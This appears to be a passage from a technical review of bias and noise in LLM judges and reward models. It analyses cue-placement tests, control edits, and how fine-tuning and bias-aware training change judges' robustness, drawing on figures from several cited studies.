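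The statistical tests cannot separate noise from bias. The Wilson interval shows only how precisely researchers have measured the mixture of the two. McNemar's test detects only a change in accuracy, and random noise also changes accuracy, because it pulls any judge that does better than chance towards 50%. The test's results therefore do not confirm that the damage comes from systematic bias and not from random noise, although Zhou and colleagues take them as confirmation.

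Claude's clean results, 3,777 correct verdicts and 727 wrong ones, show how strong this effect can be. If an edit replaced a random 20% of verdicts with coin tosses, about 378 correct verdicts would become wrong and only 73 wrong ones would become correct, because Claude started with five times as many correct verdicts. McNemar's statistic would be about 205, far above the threshold for significance, even though the edit favoured neither side.

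It is more informative to compare the rate of change among correct verdicts with the rate among wrong ones. Under pure coin tossing, both would be r/2. The published counts for Claude and for Prometheus-7B, a fine-tuned generative judge, give the following rates:

| Judge | Right to wrong | Rate | Wrong to right | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 of 3,777 | 10.2% | 291 of 727 | 40.0% |
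| Prometheus-7B | 1,251 of 2,976 | 42.0% | 352 of 1,528 | 23.0% |

Prometheus changed correct verdicts much more often than wrong ones, as expected of a judge that favours the cue. If all its changes from wrong to right were coin tosses, r would be 0.46 and b would be about 0.35. Prometheus would then be both very noisy and very biased, and its BSR of about 42% would overstate the bias.

Claude's results do not fit the model, which would need a negative value of b to produce them. One possible reason is that wrong verdicts probably cluster on close pairs, where almost any edit can change the verdict. The filter may also have made the altered pairs clearer than the originals, since it kept only those on which Gemini agreed with the human label after the edit. Or Claude may mark responses down for containing the cue, which would correct some of its mistakes when the cue is in the worse response.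 We can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

### Control edits

The remedy is to make a second edit that disturbs the text as much as the first but carries no biasing cue. In the model, this control edit has b = 0, so it turns a share BSR₀ = r/2 of the correct verdicts wrong. Substituting 2BSR₀ for r in the formula and solving for b gives

b = (BSR − BSR₀) / (1 − 2BSR₀).

Before training, the judge's BSR₀ is 15.0% and the formula gives (0.22 − 0.15)/0.70 = 0.10. After training, BSR₀ is 3.0% and the formula gives (0.199 − 0.03)/0.94 = 0.18. The control thus recovers both the gain in steadiness and the increase in bias.

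The flips in the experiment by Ryu and colleagues were lopsided, so real noise may not behave like a fair coin. The plain difference BSR − BSR₀ is still useful. As long as the control and the biasing edit cause the same amount of noise, the difference equals (1 − r)b, which is at most b, so it gives a conservative estimate of the bias.

A good control has to alter the text in the same way as the bias test, but without adding the cue. Repeating the unaltered text, as in CALM, measures only run-to-run variation. A judge with a 100% consistency rate on repeated text may still change its verdict when a sentence is rewritten, for reasons unrelated to the cue.

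When a language model rewrites a text to change one feature, it may also change others, for example by correcting typos. *RATE* (2024) addresses this problem for reward models by rewriting each text twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and comparing the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. In one example, an original with the feature scored −7.6 and a rewrite without it scored −5.6, which suggests that the feature lowers the score by two points. But a second rewrite that restored the feature also scored −5.6, so on that comparison the feature made no difference, and the apparent bias came from something else the rewriter had changed.

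One test in *RATE* deliberately makes sensitivity to noise look like bias. It uses texts in which an irrelevant feature, starting with a vowel, is correlated with typos. With a single rewrite, the reward model appears to penalize texts for starting with a vowel, although the typos caused the change in score. Rewriting in both directions is inexpensive, at about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

The right control depends on the cue. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested whether judges favour answers with source labels and citation markers. They compared these answers with longer versions that had no markers, and with versions that contained only source names, only evidence or only sentence numbers. Added length did not explain the markers' effect. Full citations and the versions with only source names influenced judges most, which suggests that the judges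 responded to apparent authority.

In one part of their study, Brown and colleagues asked the judge to list the errors in a failed attempt, and compared their biasing note with a neutral note of the same length. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as the neutral one, so the mere presence of an extra sentence does not explain the bias. For pass-or-fail verdicts, they ran the judge three times with the note and three times without it, and attributed any change in the majority verdict to the note. Taking a majority reduces noise but doesn't eliminate it. If a judge is right about an item in 70% of runs, the majority of three is right 78% of the time, so three runs without any note would still give the wrong majority verdict 22% of the time.

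Reward models provide another kind of evidence because they give scores as well as verdicts. Random changes to the scores can reverse close verdicts in both directions, but they should roughly cancel out in the average score gap between the better and the worse response. Zhou and colleagues found that this gap shrank in all seven reward models they tested. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 9.15 to 8.54, even though the fall in accuracy was not significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.056). The smaller gap suggests a real effect, though removing a feature from the better response may sometimes have lowered its quality.

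### Putting the cue on the better response

Even with a perfect control for noise, a test can miss a bias if the cue always appears in the better response or always in the worse one. In JudgeBiasBench, the rewritten style cues always appear in the worse response. A judge that has learned to penalize citations or confident language will therefore keep its correct verdicts and look robust, although it may reject a good answer for containing a genuine citation. The data that Zhou and colleagues use to train judges against these style biases also puts the cues in the worse response, so a judge could learn the penalty in training and then score well on the test because of it.

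The identity tests have the opposite limitation. They always add the remark to the better response, so they detect a judge that penalizes women but not one that favours them. The position test puts the better response first in the clean version and second in the altered one. It detects a preference for the first position, but a judge that favours the second may not score any lower when the order changes.

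One-sided tests are still common. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) introduces tests for authority and formatting, and both put the cue on incorrect answers. In the formatting test, the incorrect answer has equations and step headings, while the correct one is plain text.

CALM's sentiment test shows what this design can miss. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo rewrite an answer in an emotional tone, and they did this separately for the better and the worse answer in each pair. The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same:

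| Judge | Sad tone, worse answer | Sad tone, better answer | Cheerful tone, worse answer | Cheerful tone, better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91.6% | 65.9% | 91.0% | 80.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 92.0% | 27.1% | 88.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.3% | 34.3% | 97.0% | 72.7% |
| GLM-4 | 90.7% | 30.6% | 90.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.0% | 25.9% | 97.6% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 92.9% | 30.7% | 87.1% | 72.6% |

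With a sad tone added to the worse answer, Claude ranked second of the six judges for robustness and ChatGPT fifth. With the same tone added to the better answer, ChatGPT ranked first and Claude last. The judges mostly penalized emotional language, which doesn't change the verdict when the emotional answer was already rejected. A benchmark that added the tone only to worse answers would therefore have made Claude look nearly immune, even though the tone changed about three quarters of its verdicts when added to better answers.

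It is debatable whether all of this is bias. In one of CALM's examples, the question was whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page running from "lever" to "litter". Claude first preferred a formal answer and then rejected an angry version of it, explaining that the tone might put some users off. Many users would agree. (Claude also called the formal answer accurate, although it claimed that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet. That is a judgment error, and it was there before anyone added the cue.)

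Comparing judges with people can help settle what counts as irrelevant. Soumik showed two people 30 pairs of texts, each pair giving the same content in markdown and in plain prose. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time. This suggests that formatting influences those judges more than it influences people, but there were only two annotators, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

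Several recent studies test each cue in both directions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) makes a positive and a negative version of each of seven cues from the same baseline answer. A fixed template adds four of the cues without changing the answer itself. For the other three, a language model rewrites the answer, and human raters found no measurable change in quality. Because both versions start from the same answer, researchers can tell whether the judge rewards the cue, penalizes it or reacts to any change.

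Brown and colleagues always made their note contradict the judge's original verdict, so the note was false when the verdict was correct and true when it was wrong. The note led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to overturn 18% of its correct verdicts and correct 30% of its wrong ones. BSR would include only the first figure. On four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success, so a test that used only claims of success would have understated the problem there.

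Zhao and colleagues put citations on the wrong answer in some pairs and on the correct answer in others. They also used pairs with the same content, where the right verdict is a tie, and subtracted the plain answer's share of wins from the cited answer's. GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer in 85.8% of the equal pairs drawn from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. But when one answer was clearly wrong, the three commercial judges still chose the correct one at least 93.0% of the time. A cue can therefore strongly influence close decisions while barely affecting obvious ones, so a bias test made up of obvious pairs will miss most of the cue's influence.

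### Padded and truncated answers

Testing for length bias requires a special version of the two-sided test, which Soumik's padded and truncated pairs provide. Padding lengthened answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts, and truncation cut answers averaging 485 words to about 40% of their length. For the padded pairs, he subtracts the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. The score runs from −1 to +1 and is positive when the evaluator favors longer answers.

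| Judge | Padded pairs: preference for length | Truncated pairs: complete answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Measuring length bias requires both columns. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would score 100% on the truncated pairs, just like a judge that reads both answers carefully, but their scores on the padded pairs would differ. A judge that always prefers the shorter answer would score −1 on the padded pairs and 0% on the truncated ones, yet a test that penalized only a preference for longer answers would rate it as perfectly robust.

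The signed score also has a weakness, because opposite preferences cancel out. GPT-4o's score of −0.04 could mean that it called nearly every padded pair a tie, which is correct, or that it chose the longer and the shorter answer about equally often, which is noise. Reporting the share of ties would distinguish these cases.

Even a simple cue like length needs checking. In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, the supposedly expanded text was shorter than the original, so Soumik had to score each pair by actual length instead of the intended label.

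The truncated set has only 25 pairs, so Llama's 88% means three wrong verdicts. It is also easy, since a 182-word fragment of a 485-word answer is plainly incomplete. A judge with a mild bias against long answers could pass it and still reject a good answer that is only slightly longer than the competing one.

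## How fine-tuned evaluators compare with untuned models

Fine-tuned judges usually resist some biases better than an untuned model and others worse. But most comparisons use models that differ in much more than their judge training. In the few studies that compare a judge with its own base model, the fine-tuned judge usually does better, though most of these studies measure only one kind of robustness.

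### Uneven profiles on JudgeBiasBench

Zhou and colleagues ran their bias tests on four fine-tuned generative judges. The table compares the judges' results on 11 of the 12 biases with those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a prompted judge. Except in the last row, the figures are BSR, the percentage of correct verdicts that the cue overturned.

| Cue | Qwen2.5-7B (prompted) | JudgeLM-7B | Auto-J-13B | Prometheus-7B | Selene-1-Mini |
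|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 36.2 | 59.1 | 73.8 | 51.2 | 23.9 |
| Attractive formatting | 42.2 | 35.9 | 61.9 | 53.2 | 47.9 |
| Assertiveness | 23.3 | 26.3 | 45.5 | 68.4 | 43.8 |
| Sycophancy | 27.6 | 38.8 | 50.3 | 45.4 | 30.0 |
| Sentiment | 12.3 | 23.9 | 32.7 | 51.4 | 20.6 |
| Concreteness | 15.9 | 30.7 | 75.1 | 68.6 | 25.9 |
| Gender | 22.0 | 27.3 | 18.1 | 27.8 | 17.4 |
| Race | 28.8 | 40.4 | 23.8 | 30.1 | 19.5 |
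| Majority opinion | 31.0 | 40.8 | 31.6 | 25.2 | 18.6 |
| "Wait, wait, wait" | 33.7 | 9.7 | 19.2 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| Position | 30.0 | 31.5 | 15.5 | 30.8 | 15.1 |
| All 12 biases | 26.9 | 31.6 | 38.5 | 42.4 | 23.9 |
| Accuracy on unaltered pairs | 71.8 | 53.4 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

JudgeLM is one of the more uneven evaluators. When the words "wait, wait, wait" appeared just before the worse response, it abandoned 9.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 33.7% for Qwen. But it abandoned 59.1% because of length, compared with 36.2% for Qwen, and 40.4% because of a remark about race, compared with 28.8%. Auto-J was about half as sensitive to position as Qwen, but twice as sensitive to length and nearly five times as sensitive to concreteness (added figures and technical terms).

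All four fine-tuned judges were less easily swayed than Qwen by the "wait" phrase, but more easily swayed by assertive, flattering, emotional or concrete-sounding answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that current fine-tuning may inadvertently train judges to rely on superficial correlations.

However, the comparison depends on the untuned model. Qwen3-8B changed 7.1% of its correct verdicts after the "wait" phrase, a smaller share than any of the fine-tuned judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo, also untuned for judging, had a length BSR of 66.0%, higher than three of the four fine-tuned judges.

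The judges also have different base models. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) lists Vicuna as the base model of JudgeLM and LLaMA2-chat as the base model of Auto-J. Both base models date from 2023 and are older than Qwen2.5, so some of the biases in the table may predate the models' training as judges.

JudgeLM's low accuracy is another problem, because it means JudgeLM has fewer correct verdicts to lose. On the 500 pairs in the "wait" test, JudgeLM started with 258 correct verdicts and lost about 25, while Qwen started with 441 and lost about 149. Qwen's BSR was more than three times as high, but it still kept more correct verdicts than JudgeLM, about 292 compared with 233.

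Position bias probably also contributes to that result. In the "wait" and position tests, the better response always comes first in the unaltered pair. Qwen was right on 88.2% and 85.6% of those pairs but on only 62.7–73.4% in the other ten tests, which suggests that it favours the first response. Correct verdicts that depend on this preference may be easy to overturn. JudgeLM was right on 51.6% of the pairs in both tests, so it had no such advantage to lose. Position bias can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-8B shows a similar jump in accuracy but was mostly unaffected by the phrase.

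JudgeBiasBench has no control edits, but the changes in each direction give a hint of how much of each score is noise:

| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (prompted) | 27.4% | 32.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (prompted) | 34.9% | 8.5% |
| Selene-1-Mini | 24.1% | 15.0% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Auto-J-13B | 38.9% | 13.0% |

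Qwen changed its wrong verdicts at least as readily as its correct ones, as we might expect if many of its changes were noise. The three fine-tuned judges changed mostly in the direction of the cue. They may therefore be steadier than Qwen but more biased, which would fit a trade-off between noise robustness and bias resistance. But a strong bias towards the cue also keeps wrong verdicts wrong, so the last column doesn't measure noise alone. GPT-3.5-Turbo shows the same pattern without any judge training.

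### The same model before and after training

Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge, so the model can be compared before and after training. They first trained it to imitate a small number of judgments written by GPT-4o, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for breaking the output format. The version in the table below was trained without examples built to expose bias.

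The table also compares Selene-1-Mini with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two are probably a matched pair, since Selene's full name, Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B, suggests a Llama-3.1-8B base. But this is unconfirmed, as Zhou and colleagues use Selene only as an outside baseline and don't present the two as matched.

| Model | BSR | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, with cue | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
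|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 37.1 | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| The same model after judge training | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.6 | 71.2 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 30.3 | 57.0 | 50.8 |
| Selene-1-Mini | 23.9 | 75.2 | 60.8 | 80.2 | 24.9 | 60.6 | 58.0 |

After fine-tuning, Qwen's BSR fell by about a quarter and its accuracy rose on all four general benchmarks. This suggests that ordinary judge training can reduce bias without reducing accuracy, and that fine-tuning does not inherently make a judge more biased.

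Selene also has a lower BSR than Llama and does better on three of the general benchmarks. The exception is JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the factually and logically correct answer in a pair. Selene scored 24.9% there and Llama 30.3%. A generative judge passes an item on these benchmarks only if it chooses correctly with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

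Both comparisons rely on a single BSR for all 12 biases. Zhou and colleagues don't break it down by type for the trained Qwen or the untuned Llama, so one bias could have grown while the overall BSR fell. Selene's scores for formatting (47.9%) and assertiveness (43.8%) are high enough to make that possible.

Zhou and colleagues also turned the same Qwen model into a reward model, which had the opposite effect. They trained it on preference pairs to score the preferred response above the other by a set margin. This made it easier to mislead, with a BSR of 33.3% compared with 24.6% for the prompted model. Both figures cover only the nine of 12 tests that reward models take. The 24.6% is an average weighted by the number of pairs in each test, and the prompted model's BSR on all 12 was 26.9%. The reward model was also more accurate on unaltered pairs from the nine tests, at 77.0% compared with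 68.2%.

The two models differ in task format as well as weights, so the apparent trade of bias resistance for accuracy may not be due to fine-tuning alone. The prompted model is given both answers together, while the reward model is given one at a time. That difference can make a model more or less biased regardless of what it learned from the preference pairs.

### Consistency gains in SAGE

The widest set of matched comparisons concerns consistency. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six fine-tuned judges and their base models on SAGE, a benchmark that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. For each question, the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts.

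Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge prefers answer i when i comes first and j second, −1 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. A judge that ignores order always has yᵢⱼ = −yⱼᵢ. Intra-Pair Instability (IPI) is the share of pairs that break this rule:

IPI = (1/15) Σ 1[yᵢⱼ ≠ −yⱼᵢ],

where the sum runs over the 15 pairs. The second measure, Weak Total Order Violation (TOV), is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change before all 30 fitted a single ranking, with ties allowed. It can detect a contradiction that IPI misses. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and does so in both orders, those three pairs add nothing to IPI, but at least two verdicts have to change to break the circle.

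SAGE has an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with all six answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the IPI (lower is better) of each base model and of the judge fine-tuned from it.

| Fine-tuned judge | Base model | Easy set, base → tuned | Hard set, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.530 → 0.245 | 0.687 → 0.490 |
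| JudgeLRM-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.530 → 0.515 | 0.687 → 0.757 |
| M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 → 0.213 | 0.815 → 0.528 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.429 → 0.369 | 0.815 → 0.643 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Mistral-7B | 0.399 → 0.368 | 0.765 → 0.592 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 → 0.125 | 0.573 → 0.440 |

Eleven of the 12 comparisons favour the fine-tuned judge. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain this, since the standard deviation of IPI was below 0.003 when Feng and colleagues ran the benchmark ten times with each of two Qwen3 models. One pair may not match exactly, because they compare Prometheus with version 0.3 of Mistral-7B-Instruct but describe Prometheus's base model only as "Mistral-Instruct".

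JudgeLRM-3B was the exception on the hard set. It became less consistent on questions about facts, precise instructions and staying on topic, and slightly more consistent on mathematics and safety. Feng and colleagues suggest that the training data contained flawed preferences and that a small model is more likely to overfit to them, but they didn't test this by retraining the judge on cleaner data. Size can't be the only reason, because M-Prometheus-3B came from the same base model and improved a great deal.

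A fine-tuned evaluator can also improve on average but get worse in one area. Prometheus improved slightly on the easy set as a whole, but its IPI on safety questions rose from 0.226 to 0.337.

The TOV results follow almost the same pattern. JudgeLRM-3B's score on the hard set rose from 11.2 to 11.5, while the other five judges improved on their base models. This is hardly independent evidence, because every pair that breaks the order rule needs at least one changed verdict, so TOV can't be lower than 15 times IPI. For all ten models on the hard set, TOV exceeds that minimum by less than one verdict per question. Nearly all the contradictions came from swapping the answers rather than from circular preferences.

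The gains also started from a low level. A judge that chose between the two answers at random would have an IPI of about 0.5, and one that always chose the first would have an IPI of 1. On the hard set, four of the six fine-tuned judges were still above 0.5. For comparison, when Feng and colleagues had graduate-level annotators judge a sample of questions, with different people seeing the two orders, the verdicts conflicted on 33.2% of the hard pairs.

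A judge's IPI can be high because of position bias or because its answers vary between runs, so a fall in IPI doesn't show which fault improved. Feng and colleagues didn't test typos or any bias other than position, and most biases wouldn't show up in their measures. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would score a perfect 0 on both measures if no two answers had the same length. Auto-J comes closest to this case, with low position bias and very high length bias on JudgeBiasBench. SAGE would reflect its low position bias but miss its length bias, which is its main weakness.

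### Accuracy outside the training data

An evaluator can also be consistent but good at only a narrow range of tasks. Huang and colleagues evaluated four judge models from 2023 on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two answers, Prometheus to score one answer, and Auto-J to do both.

JudgeLM and Prometheus each did well at the task their developers trained them for, but poorly on the other's test. JudgeLM-7B matched the reference verdict on 82.4% of its own test items, close to GPT-4's 84.2% and well above GPT-3.5's 72.6%. On Prometheus's test, its scores had a correlation of only 0.398 with the reference scores, against 0.636 for GPT-3.5. Prometheus-13B had a correlation of 0.864 on its own test, higher than GPT-4's 0.742, but it was right on only 24.6% of JudgeLM's test items when it had to choose between two answers. That rose to 54.2% when it scored the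 answers separately and the researchers compared the scores, so part of the failure came from the pairwise format.

JudgeLM's and Prometheus's tests aren't equally fair to all models, because GPT-4 supplied the reference labels and much of the training data. A judge can therefore do well on them by reproducing GPT-4's habits.

LLMBar, a test of whether judges notice that an answer fails to follow instructions, gives stronger evidence of bias. Its adversarial items pair a correct answer with an incorrect one that looks better, for example because it is more fluent or detailed. The four judges chose the correct answer in 16.5–46.8% of cases, depending on the judge and the subset, and GPT-4 did so in 64.2–76.6%. A judge that merely lacked knowledge should score near 50%, the result of guessing, so scores of 20% or 30% suggest a systematic preference for the better-looking answer.

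Huang and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made little difference to fine-tuned judges. Auto-J's accuracy was 58.3% when they asked it to look specifically for factual errors in answers to questions, compared with 59.6% with its usual prompt. JudgeLM and PandaLM still gave the verdict first when the prompt asked them to reason before deciding. The researchers conclude that the judges had lost the general ability to follow instructions, but in their results on SALAD-Bench, a safety test, a prompt about safety raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

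Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%. It also cut GPT-4's accuracy from 75.8% to 64.9%, so part of JudgeLM's drop may come from the examples rather than the fine-tuning.

Researchers in one study argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for one task. To support this, they trained DeBERTa, a small model that outputs only a label, and it scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, about a point below JudgeLM itself. They also trained a Vicuna model to write verdicts, which agreed more closely with DeBERTa's than with GPT-4's (F1 scores of 82.7 and 65.0, where 100 is full agreement). A judge that barely outperforms a small classifier on its own test may be using little of its base model's knowledge.

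Huang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned judges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but not with Vicuna or LLaMA before judge training. Their results show that the judges lack generality but can't show how much of it training removed, because a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 may never have had much.

Singh and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of training data. They had models answer mathematics problems with known answers and divided the models into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of the problems in one attempt, and a strong group, which solved 42–50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. They fine-tuned each of three base models with each of three methods, once on the weak group's answers and once on the strong group's, which gave nine judges of each kind.

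If Acc_strong(J_weak) is the accuracy on strong models' answers of a judge trained on weak ones, then

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak).

This was negative for all nine judges trained on weak models' answers. Strong models may make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to spot, but two results suggest that this isn't the main reason. First, training on strong models' answers improved accuracy on those answers in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 percentage points with DPO but only slightly with supervised fine-tuning. Second, eight of the nine judges trained on strong models' answers did worse on weak models' answers, whose mistakes should be easier to spot. The judges mostly did best on the kind of answer they had trained on.

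Nearly all of the fine-tuned evaluators were less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. The largest base model, Mistral-24B, had the biggest drop with each training method. When Singh and colleagues continued training three judges on newer answers from strong models, the gap between the judges' performance on weak and strong models' answers narrowed for all three.

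A fine-tuned judge may perform better in robustness tests that resemble its training data than it will in use. But these experiments compare fine-tuned judges only with one another, so they can't show whether an untuned model would have performed better under the same change.

### Harmless edits and a misleading cue in the same judge

None of these studies measures sensitivity to surface noise and several biases in the same judge before and after fine-tuning. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) comes closest, but its judges do an unusual job. They read a log of an AI agent's failed attempt at a task and name the step where the agent went wrong.

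They used 311 logs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The benchmark's creators had caused each failure by inserting an error at one step. The logs normally record the agent's reasoning at every step, but here the recorded reasoning stopped after the error. In 310 of the 311 logs, the last step with reasoning was the faulty one, so a judge could find it without understanding the game.

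Xu and Gao fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, each with two random seeds, and tested them on tasks that were not in their training data. All four fine-tuned judges scored 99.7–100%, while GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% without fine-tuning. Xu and Gao then used DeepSeek V4 Pro to fill the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible sentences about the task, so the reasoning ran to the end of the log but the error stayed in the same place. The fine-tuned judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

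The results for Qwen3-8B include harmless edits as well. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Version of the log | Untuned | Tuned, first run | Tuned, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Field names removed | 45.3 | 99.4 | 98.4 |
| Generic sentence added to each step before the error | 53.1 | not run | 99.7 |
| Generic sentence added to each step after the error | 50.5 | 86.5 | 98.4 |
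| Task-related reasoning added after the error | 46.9 | 64.0 | 68.8 |

The untuned model lost 6.1 points when the field names were removed, while the tuned models lost at most 1.3. Rewording the faulty step changed the untuned model's accuracy by about one point and did not change the tuned model's. Fine-tuning made the judge steadier on these edits, which are the study's closest equivalent to surface noise. However, when reasoning was added, the untuned model lost 4.5 points and the tuned models lost 35.7 and 30.9.

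Compared with the untuned model, the fine-tuned judge is more robust to some changes and less robust to others, and one shortcut probably explains both differences. A judge that looks for the place where the reasoning stops relies little on field names or exact wording, so it stays consistent when those change but fails when the stopping place moves.

Despite their larger drop, the 8-billion-parameter judges still found more errors in the altered logs than the untuned model did (64.0% and 68.8% against 46.9%). The smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got worse on the altered logs after training, finding 2.3% or 0.6% of the errors compared with 6.1% before. On the original logs, it went from finding 5.5% of the errors to nearly all of them.

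The added text itself accounts for only a small part of the losses. It lowered GPT-4.1's score by 4.2 points and the scores of both Claude Sonnet 5 and a simple classifier by 9.0 points. The classifier processes one step at a time, so it can't detect where the reasoning ends.

A common test for bias checks whether a judge's answers follow a cue when it is moved. That test would have missed the fine-tuned judges' dependence on the cue, because at most 8.4% of their answers followed it to the last step. Most of the correct answers they lost went to other steps after the error, so only the fall in accuracy revealed the dependence.

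The study covers one agent, one type of artificial error and one strong cue, and it doesn't cover typos. It also reports net changes in accuracy, which can be small even when many answers change, because some become correct and others become wrong. Xu and Gao also didn't train a copy of each model on logs in which the reasoning continued after the error. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether fine-tuning in general causes the losses, or only fine-tuning on data with such an easy shortcut.

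## What correcting one bias does to the rest of a judge's behaviour

When a judge relies on a shortcut learned from its training data, adding examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer usually reduces the resulting bias. It can also lower accuracy on ordinary pairs, create the opposite bias or make the judge call too many ties, and a stronger correction often does more damage. Of the experiments below, only the paraphrase training by Wu and colleagues measures surface noise.

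### Wrong answers that carry the cue

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, bias-aware training, starts with ordinary preference records. They have GPT-4o write extra wrong answers to the same questions, each with a subtle mistake and one biasing feature. For the request "What's 2 plus 2 but spooky", the better answer gives 4 in a spooky voice, and the new wrong answer declares that the result is "undoubtedly" 666. A judge that rewards confidence prefers the wrong answer, and training pushes it toward the better one. They add the bandwagon, reflection and position cues in the same way as in JudgeBiasBench.

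GPT-4o also checks that the better answer is still better, which removes 11.9% of the new examples. Two annotators examined 100 of the remaining rewritten examples. The better answer was still better in 96, but only 87 had the intended feature, so some examples teach the judge little about bias.

A generative judge is trained in the same two stages as in the paper's ordinary judge training. It first learns to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning, here on 100 examples of each bias, and then learns by reinforcement, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The judge writes four judgments of each pair. A correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and bad formatting loses half a point. GRPO makes judgments that score above their group's average more probable and the others less probable. If all four are correct and well formatted, none scores above the average, so the judge learns mainly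 from pairs it sometimes gets wrong.

A reward model learns from all the wrong answers to a question at once. If s⁺ is its score for the better answer, s⁻ its score for the original worse answer and s̃ᵢ its scores for the added ones, it minimizes

−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ)) ],

where τ is a constant that Zhou and colleagues set to 0.5. This is a contrastive loss, known as InfoNCE. Suppose the better answer scores 2, the ordinary wrong answer scores 1 and a wrong answer with a fake citation also scores 2. The loss is 0.76. If the model lowers the score of the fake citation to 1, the loss drops to 0.24. Without the added answer, the loss would have been only 0.13 from the start, and the model would have had little reason to change.

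The table compares bias-aware training with ordinary judge training of the same base model. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Training | BSR | Clean pairs | Pairs with cue | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, generative | Ordinary | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| | Bias-aware | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
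| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | Ordinary | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 89.9 | 60.9 | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| | Bias-aware | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 90.6 | 58.3 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | Ordinary | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 89.4 | 60.6 | 72.1 | 67.3 |
| | Bias-aware | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 89.9 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 70.1 |

BSR fell by about half in the generative judge and by about two thirds in the reward models. Qwen's BSR fell by 16.1 points in total, from 26.9% before any tuning to 10.8%, and ordinary judge training accounted for 6.2 of those points.

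The comparison with ordinary training also shows losses that a comparison with the untuned model would miss. The bias-aware generative judge beat untuned Qwen on all four general benchmarks but did slightly worse on all four than the judge with ordinary training. The largest loss, 3.7 points, was on JudgeBench. Both reward models also scored lower on JudgeBench, but higher on the other three benchmarks. All three judges became 1.0 to 2.6 points less accurate on clean pairs.

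The drop on JudgeBench is avoidable. When Zhou and colleagues trained the Qwen reward model on the biased examples but kept the ordinary loss function, which compares two answers at a time, its BSR fell from 33.3% to 14.4% and its JudgeBench score rose from 60.9% to 63.1%. It lost about a point on RewardBench and on clean pairs, so this version kept most of the benefit with less harm to other scores.

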